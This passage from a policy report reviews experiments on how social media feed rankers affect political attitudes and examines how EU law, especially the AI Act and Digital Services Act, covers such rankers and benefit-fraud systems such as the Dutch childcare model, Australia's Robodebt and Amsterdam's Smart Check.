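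The posts the ranker picked were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side, and readers said the posts made them feel worse about that side. Readers also did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers reordered the posts by what readers said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but readers may have seen more posts that matched their views.

Comparing the ranker's selections with posts from the accounts people chose to follow is useful because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any system. But the audit measured reactions to single posts, and researchers have needed field experiments to find out whether a ranked feed changes what people think weeks later.

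### The 2020 election experiment and the dispute over it

Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to run the largest such experiment, published in *Science* in 2023. From late September to late December 2020, they gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others with the usual ranked feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

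The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that the change had large effects on what people saw and did. People with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms each day than the average US monthly user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. Compared with the ranked feed, the chronological feed on Facebook contained 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43 per cent less uncivil content.

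After three months, the researchers found no significant difference in political knowledge, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing party and its supporters).

Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

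Guess and colleagues did not report that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used another Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The comparison group's ranked feed may therefore have contained unusually few stories from untrustworthy sources. *Science* published the criticism with an editorial saying that Meta's emergency measures may have influenced the study's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

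A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 per cent for the whole experiment, and did nothing to the chronological feed, then the chronological feed would normally contain

(1.69 × 0.76) − 1 ≈ 28 per cent

more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, instead of 69 per cent more. The finding would shrink by more than half but would not reverse. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues accept that a surge in election misinformation could have made the true effect of Meta's changes larger than their estimate, so the 28 per cent is only a guide.

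The criticism is weaker for the result on attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment during the same election, which cut what participants saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent and found no measurable effect on a range of outcomes chosen in advance. That experiment probably overlapped with the emergency changes too. But if removing most of this content did not measurably change views, a 24 per cent reduction is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

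### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it increased untrustworthy content and reduced uncivil content. Another approach is to keep the platform's ranking and move only one kind of post.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's help. The details here come from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices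 and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed.

The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for a week. One experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent by pushing them far down the feed, and the other raised it by 23 per cent by inserting extra ones. Each experiment had its own control group.

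Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American partisans. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

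These estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The effect on emotions also looks brief. People reported about 5 points less anger (on a 100-point scale) while scrolling through the calmer feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference. Still, two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is harder to explain by chance than either result alone.

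The platform might lose little by ranking this way. Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, though the samples were too small to rule out losses a company would care about.

### Switching X's own algorithm on

Neither experiment shows what happens when someone starts using a ranked feed. Almost everyone in the Meta study had been using one for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this on X, where users can choose between a ranked and a chronological feed (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active US users to stay on one or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

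Switching it on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who changed to the ranked one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

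Party loyalty and affective polarisation didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, although that part of the experiment included about three times as many people.

The researchers think the accounts people follow explain the difference. X's ranker showed 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, about 60 per cent more of its posts would have come from conservative accounts than if they had never switched.

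This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. The results held up after the researchers adjusted for such traits, but the two groups might also differ in ways nobody measured. The estimated effects of switching on the algorithmic feed come from only about 1,200 people, and the interval for the question about Trump runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. These effects also seem to occur mostly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

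### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | More conservative views on policy and news; none on feelings towards the parties |
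| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | None detected |

The two experiments that took people off a ranked feed agree with each other, even though they involved different companies and years, so the evidence is less contradictory than the headlines suggest. Finding no effect from removal doesn't rule out an earlier effect, because the algorithm's influence may persist after people stop using the ranked feed.

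A week of reordered posts changed feelings towards the other party, while seven weeks of X's whole algorithm did not, probably because the reordering changed the amount of hostile content more. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of it or added more, whereas X's ranker changes the mix of topics, sources and entertainment together. Feelings about parties are also slow to change, and people may have firmer views of their opponents than of a foreign president.

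Platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up about 13.5 per cent of participants' Facebook feeds in 2020 and roughly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. A ranker that mostly orders non-political posts has less opportunity to change people's politics. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), the academic leaders of the Meta project said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the trial may have been too short or that people had too many other sources of information.

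Running trials like these for longer or with more people would remove only some of their limits. If Guess and colleagues had split their Facebook users evenly and asked a yes-or-no question, a simple comparison of the two groups would reliably have detected only shifts of about 1.8 percentage points or more. Using people's earlier answers makes smaller shifts detectable, but the researchers could still have missed a half-point shift, like the one in the earlier example of a feed that changes 200,000 minds.

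A trial also changes the feeds of only a few thousand people. Politicians and publishers learn which posts the ranker promotes and write more of them, so a participant with a chronological feed still sees posts written for the ranked one, including posts shared by friends who found them there. If rankers have made political speech angrier in general, both groups in the experiment see that angrier speech, and comparing them can't reveal the effect.

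X's ranker is fairly good evidence that influential narrow systems exist, since adopting it changed people's opinions on current political issues within two months. The evidence on Facebook and Instagram is weaker. Their rankers strongly affect what people see and how long they stay, but nobody has shown that the rankers changed political attitudes during the 2020 campaign.

### How recommenders left the AI Act's high-risk list

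The text of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 added an entry to Annex III for AI that very large social media platforms use to recommend content posted by users. Parliament argued that platforms of this size can strongly influence public opinion and elections. The entry was based on the system's use and a measure of the platform's reach taken from the Digital Services Act, not on generality or compute.

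The negotiators dropped this entry from the final Act. According to a recital, AI embedded in very large platforms already comes under the Digital Services Act's rules on risk, which is a reasonable argument against duplicating them. The AI Act's high-risk duties, such as data quality, technical documentation and accuracy, also suit products whose outputs can be right or wrong. It is hard to define accuracy for a feed, except as correctly predicting what people will click on.

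Annex III includes AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. But under paragraph 437 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, general content recommenders that include political posts "should not be classified as high-risk", although the Commission accepts that they have the potential to influence political opinions. Classification depends on the system's aim, so one that is only "incidentally capable" of electoral influence doesn't qualify.

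The draft also classifies a system intended to sway voters as high-risk even if it sways nobody, because its actual result is "immaterial". A recommender built to target political advertisements would therefore count as high-risk even if voters ignored every advertisement, while X's ranker would not, despite its measured effects on political opinion.

The harder case is a general feed that someone adjusts for political ends. Suppose a platform's owner tells engineers to raise the weight on posts that favour one party in the month before an election. The system would then have an electoral aim, but the provider's documents normally establish intended purpose, and the owner is unlikely to write this one down. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) asks the Commission to state that recommenders tuned to amplify or suppress electoral content are high-risk.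 EPD expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Even if the Commission agrees, someone would still have to discover the tuning.

### The Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as very large once it averages 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The same threshold applies whether its ranking system has a billion parameters or is a short formula.

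A very large platform has four duties that bear directly on its feed:

- At least once a year, and before it launches features likely to have a critical impact, it must assess systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate, fundamental rights, minors and mental health. It has to consider how its recommender contributes to them.
- It must take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.
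- It must pay for an independent audit every year.
- It must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict their interests or behaviour.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks. This could help with studies like that of Bagchi and colleagues, who had to infer the effect of Meta's 63 emergency changes from the outside because the public still doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did.

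The experiments give some reason to doubt the fourth duty, which is to offer a feed without profiling. This helps people who want such a feed, but three-quarters of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' sample were on the default ranked feed. Those who switched away from it kept their opinions and the accounts they followed. If the alternative is a chronological feed, it may also contain more untrustworthy content, as Facebook's did. Changes to the default feed, which fall under the second duty, could affect far more people.

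### Enforcement so far

The Commission has opened several cases about recommender design. In April 2024 it began investigating Meta's demotion of political content on Facebook and Instagram, and in May it began investigating whether the two platforms draw children into "rabbit holes" of similar material. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened a case on whether TikTok had done enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender during elections.

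The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023. In January 2025 it ordered the company to hand over internal documents on its recommender and recent changes to it. A year later, within days of X releasing its new code, the Commission extended the investigation to the switch to a ranker based on Grok. X received the first fine under the Act, €120 million in December 2025, for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data, not for its ranking.

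The Commission went furthest against TikTok. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that the app's addictive design breaks the law, citing its highly personalised recommender, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. TikTok could still respond before any final decision. At that point, no case about how a social media feed ranks posts had led to a fine.

National courts can also act. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and ordered Meta to stop overriding users' choice of feed. The group had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. The ruling made users' existing right to choose a feed usable, but it did not change the default ranking.

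### What remains uncovered

For the largest platforms in the EU, the Digital Services Act closes most of the gap in coverage. A platform's feed ranker falls below every generality threshold and is not on the high-risk list, but the Act still requires its operator to assess its effect on elections. This duty is weak because each platform judges its own risks first, and the law sets no limit on how far a feed may shift users' opinions or hostility. To show that a platform's measures are inadequate, a regulator needs the kind of evidence that Gauthier and colleagues spent seven weeks gathering from thousands of paid participants.

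Smaller platforms have much lighter duties. They must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms of service, and the smallest firms are exempt from that too. The threshold counts users across the EU, so a platform that everyone in Czechia used would have about 11 million users, less than a quarter of the required number. It could influence a Czech election more than a very large platform that few Czechs use, but it would not have to assess that risk.

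Outside the EU, coverage depends on the country. Britain's Online Safety Act also uses thresholds that combine user numbers with the presence of a recommender, but its main duties concern illegal content and the protection of children. California and New York have passed laws restricting personalised feeds for minors. The United States has no federal counterpart to the Digital Services Act's risk assessments. Any law that told platforms how to rank political posts for adults would face a First Amendment challenge, since the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that curating a feed can be protected expression. The American users in all three experiments therefore had no comparable legal protection against the effects measured.

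## Simple systems that decide on public benefits

The effects of a benefits system are easier to measure than those of a social media feed, because agencies record whom they paid and what they demanded back. Official inquiries have documented that the Dutch and Australian governments wrongly pursued large numbers of people for money. The Dutch tax administration used a small model that learned from past cases, while the Australian government relied mostly on simple arithmetic, chiefly division.

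### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax administration's benefits office pays it in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013, the office used a risk classification model to help decide which applications to check.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored so highly.

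One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

Much of the damage came from how the office recovered benefits, since a high score did not by itself cost anyone money. If parents could not document part of their costs, or had not paid their full share, the office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a hypothetical family that had received €12,000 and could not prove a payment of €400 might have to repay all €12,000. Real debts often reached tens of thousands of euros. The office also refused the usual payment plan to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

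The office also pursued people whom the model had not selected. In 2014, a fraud team suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. It is hard to say how many of the scandal's victims would have been spared without the model.

Appeals gave parents little protection. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the office to reclaim part of a benefit instead of all of it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts.

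The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 parents, and the cost of putting things right had reached billions of euros.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the calculation. The department:

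1. took the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office for a year;
2. divided it evenly among the fortnights of that year;
3. compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits;
4. asked the person to explain any shortfall;
5. demanded repayment if the person could not show that the original report was right.

Sometimes the department averaged the income over a shorter period an employer had given. Either way, the method assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight. Australian law bases these benefits on what someone actually earned each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, an expert analysis of government data found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income.

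Suppose a single woman of 30 without children earns A$1,400 a fortnight from July to December. She then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit from January to June, while earning nothing. Under the rates in YourLifeChoices' *Newstart changes 20 September 2018*, she is entitled to $550.20 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns between $104 and $254 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. Leaving aside waiting periods and other rules, she has received the right amount and owes nothing.

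Averaging gives a different answer:

- Pay for the year: 13 × $1,400 = $18,200
- Average pay: $18,200 ÷ 26 = $700 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment in each fortnight on benefits: ($150 × 0.50) + ($446 × 0.60) = $342.60
- Supposed debt: 13 × $342.60 = $4,453.80
- Debt with the 10 per cent penalty that the department could add: $4,899.18

The calculation moves half her wages into months when she had no job, and then treats her honest reports of no income as false. Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case against the government, had a similar experience. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, she told the royal commission on Robodebt that she had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. The department had spread her wages over the whole year.

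### The scale of the scheme

Australian officials matched data before Robodebt, but they used mismatches only to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review, according to the overview of the royal commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An official would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact pay records. Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, or about 14 times as many for each year. They could do this cheaply because recipients, not officials, had to find the evidence.

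Many recipients had little chance of finding the records they needed. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since closed. The department sent letters to old addresses and left out the responsible team's telephone number so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had received debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

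*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement, put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion across about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, in some cases through debt collectors or by taking tax refunds.

Automation accounts for much of the scheme's scale. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, which would have been much harder if an official had still had to investigate each case. The error was a human one, since officials decided to treat the result of dividing incomes by 26 as proof of a debt, and they could have done that division without a computer.

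### Why nobody stopped Robodebt sooner

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy's judgment. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. An appeal by the department would have led to a more authoritative ruling, but it did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so one person's success did little to help others with the same problem.

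The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also looked into the scheme. In *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), the acting Ombudsman criticised poor planning, testing and communication. But the Ombudsman's report accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available, and ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

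The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared four other people, including a former minister. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because the admissible evidence was too weak.

The scheme ended only after two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of a steady income. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November and later promised refunds.

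The cost has continued to rise. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of $112 million from 2021. The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement compensates some bereaved relatives. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

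### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model that would avoid the faults of the Dutch childcare system. The model, Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance, the benefit of last resort, and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from design to cancellation.

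The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. Developers chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that a caseworker could see which ones had raised an applicant's score.

The model was unfair even though it left out nationality. In tests on past data, it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch background more often than others, and men more often than women. Other characteristics can carry some of the same information as those the developers removed. The team then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, and the differences shrank.

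In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 new applications over three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. The city dropped it later that year.

A pilot of this size leaves few wrongly flagged people in each group, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. That uncertainty was a reason not to use the model, since the city could not show that the model was fair or useful. Amsterdam learned this before putting the model into routine use, whereas Australia expanded Robodebt nationwide without properly evaluating its pilot.

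### What counts as an AI system

The AI Act could apply to systems like these only if they met the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Most software easily meets several of the definition's seven elements, such as running on a machine and producing an output that can affect its surroundings. Whether a system qualifies usually depends on whether it infers how to produce its outputs.

The European Commission explains in its 2025 guidelines that this inference can take place while developers are building the system. A fraud model that learned from labelled cases is therefore an AI system even if it never changes after its release. Under the definition, a system "may" be adaptive, but it doesn't have to be.

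The guidelines exclude fixed rules, classical chess programs and plain averages. They also exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Established optimisation methods are excluded too, including systems that speed up or approximate a standard calculation, such as one that allocates satellite bandwidth.

The passage on optimisation names linear and logistic regression as examples of established methods. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as fraud, from a weighted sum of inputs, and is an obvious choice for a small fraud score. An agency could therefore cite the passage to argue that its benefit score is not AI.

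That argument is probably wrong. The Commission's examples in this passage concern faster calculations in physics and telecommunications, not judgements about people. Elsewhere, the guidelines list fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI. Excluding regression would also exclude software like COMPAS, the reoffending score that Boine and Rolnick describe as part of the background to the Act. Still, the Commission says each system needs its own assessment.

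Robodebt would probably fall outside the definition. Officials decided how to spread the income, how to compare it and what to do if nobody replied, and the software carried out their instructions. It did not derive anything from its rules that its designers had not specified, although a lawyer might still compare it to an expert system, which does count as AI.

The same distinction applies to voter-advice questionnaires. In its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission classifies AI that recommends parties or candidates to voters as high-risk. But footnote 112 excludes applications limited to rule-based or purely statistical matching, such as "static questionnaires with fixed scoring". Two websites could ask the same questions and recommend the same parties, but only the one whose matching method was learned from data would be likely to count as AI.

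One argument for leaving out fixed rules is that people can read them, and a court can compare them with the law without studying training data. In Robodebt, however, recipients could not see the rule because their debt notices did not explain the calculation. A simple method is easier to scrutinize only if someone outside the agency can find out what it is.

### Which benefit systems are high-risk

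An AI system that decides on benefits must also match an entry on the Act's high-risk list. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, intend to use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. Under the draft guidelines, this is read broadly. Eligibility includes both whether someone should receive assistance and how much, and a system that evaluates eligibility is covered even if it doesn't make the final decision.

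The Commission includes fraud flags, as in its sickness-benefit example, because a flag can lead to further checks, delay, suspension or refusal. A flag therefore affects access to the benefit even when an official decides whether there was fraud. Adding a human reviewer does not change the system's purpose, which matters in cases like the Dutch one, where officials reviewed applications without knowing why the model had selected them. By contrast, point 5(b), on credit scores, exempts systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud.

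The benefit must be "essential". The Commission's examples include unemployment, sickness, housing and family benefits, and childcare. Paragraph 289 excludes tax remission because it is not a benefit or service as such, even though it may support people financially. The Dutch childcare payment would presumably still qualify, since parents receive money for childcare and the tax administration only runs the scheme.

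This exclusion could treat similar families differently. Suppose one country pays parents €3,000 a year towards childcare and another takes the same amount off their tax bills. If both use the same model to look for false claims, only the first country's model would fall under point 5(a), although a mistake would cost a family the same amount in either country. Refundable tax credits, which the state pays out to people who owe too little tax to use them, are harder to classify.

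| System | AI system? | Purpose on the high-risk list? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk classification model | Yes, because it learned from past cases | Yes, point 5(a) | Yes |
| Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule | No | Yes, if software applies it | No |
| Robodebt | Probably not | Yes, point 5(a) | Probably not |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Yes | Yes, point 5(a) | Yes |
| Voter-advice questionnaire with fixed scoring | No | Yes, the entry on elections | No |

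These classifications follow the draft guidelines and assume that the provider cannot use the exemption for minor tasks. The high-risk duties would not apply before December 2027, and systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply.

The Act would therefore cover both Dutch models, but not the repayment rule that turned small errors into large debts. Robodebt's purpose fits point 5(a) almost exactly, since the scheme existed to reclaim benefits, but its method was probably too simple to count as AI. Lowering the compute thresholds would not capture Robodebt either, because it had no trained model and so used no training compute.

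### Laws that apply to any technique

A system outside the AI Act is still subject to other laws, several of which apply regardless of how the software works. Under administrative law, an agency needs a legal basis for its decisions and must establish the relevant facts. Robodebt failed on those grounds, and the Federal Court did not need to decide whether the scheme used AI. The court declared in 2021 that a debt was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data and had no other evidence of a steady income.

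Equality law also applies whether a decision rests on a model or on an official's hunch. The EU's Race Equality Directive, for example, covers social security. It does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, but a model that uses nationality may still disadvantage people of a particular ethnic origin, a form of disadvantage the directive does cover.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. If an EU agency ran a scheme like Robodebt, Article 22 could apply to debts issued without human review, even if the software only did arithmetic.

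Agencies might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay, and lenders decided whether to offer a loan. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could claim it had decided nothing, while the lender might be unable to explain the score.

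The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a score. It is less clear whether it applies to a fraud flag that only starts an investigation. A court would have to decide how heavily the official relied on the flag and whether an investigation affects someone as seriously as a refusal does. Point 5(a) is simpler to apply because it covers the flag whatever the official does with it.

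Under Article 22's exception for authorised decisions, a parliament can let an agency automate decisions on public benefits, provided that the law includes safeguards. Robodebt would not have qualified, because no Australian law authorised averaging. But a government that wanted a similar scheme could try to pass a law authorising it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also make clear that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The exception for decisions authorised by law would remain, so the proposal would probably change less for benefits than for loans. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not amend Article 22. In early 2026 the Parliament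 and the Council were still considering the proposal, and they may have adopted it since.

### Acting before people lose money

These older laws gave people some legal protection in both scandals. Averaging was unlawful from Robodebt's first day, and the Dutch authority needed no AI law to rule against the use of nationality. However, Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the Dutch ruling came seven years after the model was introduced. By then, many families had repaid money they did not owe, and some had also suffered serious non-financial harm.

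Courts can sometimes act before thousands of people receive false debts. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil society groups had challenged the legislation behind SyRI, and the court found that the legislation violated the right to private life. But these groups knew that SyRI existed and had the means to sue, while someone who receives an unexplained demand for $4,000 may not know that an automated system produced it or have the money to go to court.

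The AI Act's high-risk duties are meant to apply before an agency starts using a system. Testing Robodebt on a sample of people with known payslips would have been enough to make its errors obvious. But a legal duty to test might not have stopped the scheme. Officials already had legal advice against averaging and kept that advice out of the Cabinet proposal, so they might also have written a misleading risk assessment. Amsterdam tested its model before the Act's duties applied, and abandoned it because the city was willing to act on a bad result.

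Outside checks would make bad results harder to hide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. These proposals cover all automated decision-making, so they would apply to both a learned fraud score and a program that divides a year's wages by 26.

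## How the EU's high-risk list treats narrow systems

The benefit-fraud score is far below every compute threshold, but the AI Act still treats it as high-risk because of its purpose. The high-risk list is the Act's main way of covering narrow systems, but it leaves out some that affect many people. A system's status also depends heavily on how its provider describes it.

### From stated purpose to legal status

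Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. The provider classifies the system before release by answering three questions in order:

1. Is the intended purpose on the list?
2. If so, does one of four exemptions apply?
3. If so, does the system profile people, which cancels the exemption?

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk, a system in one of these areas must also match a specific use on a list that the European Commission describes as exhaustive in its draft guidelines of May 2026. In education, for example, the list includes software that marks exams but not software that plans school meals.

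The wording of an entry can make one system high-risk and exclude another that seems very similar. The entry on credit scores covers only assessments of people, so a system that scores companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, such a system is still not high-risk if it also assesses an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company receives the credit.

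The provider's own documents establish a system's intended purpose, so a system meant for a listed use is high-risk even if nobody has bought it yet. If the documents describe only unlisted uses, the system is not high-risk, even if a customer might foreseeably misuse it for a listed one.

A customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Suppose a benefits office buys a program that sorts incoming post into folders, then uses the folders to decide which claimants to investigate. The office has become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the help that the original provider then owes, such as technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The original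 provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

### Narrow and broad descriptions

A provider can therefore keep a product off the list by describing it narrowly. The draft guidelines make this harder for products with many possible uses. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

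As an invented example, suppose a company builds three products on the same language model and sells them to local councils.

| How the company describes the product | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| An assistant for any office task, with no exclusions | Yes |
| A tool that summarises council meetings, with all documents limited to that use | No |
| The same tool, with terms that forbid assessing benefit claims and a sales video that shows it doing so | Yes |

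Systems can also fall under the EU's high-risk list because of their generality, but this depends on the range of their advertised uses, not on the model's range of abilities or training compute. All three products use the same model.

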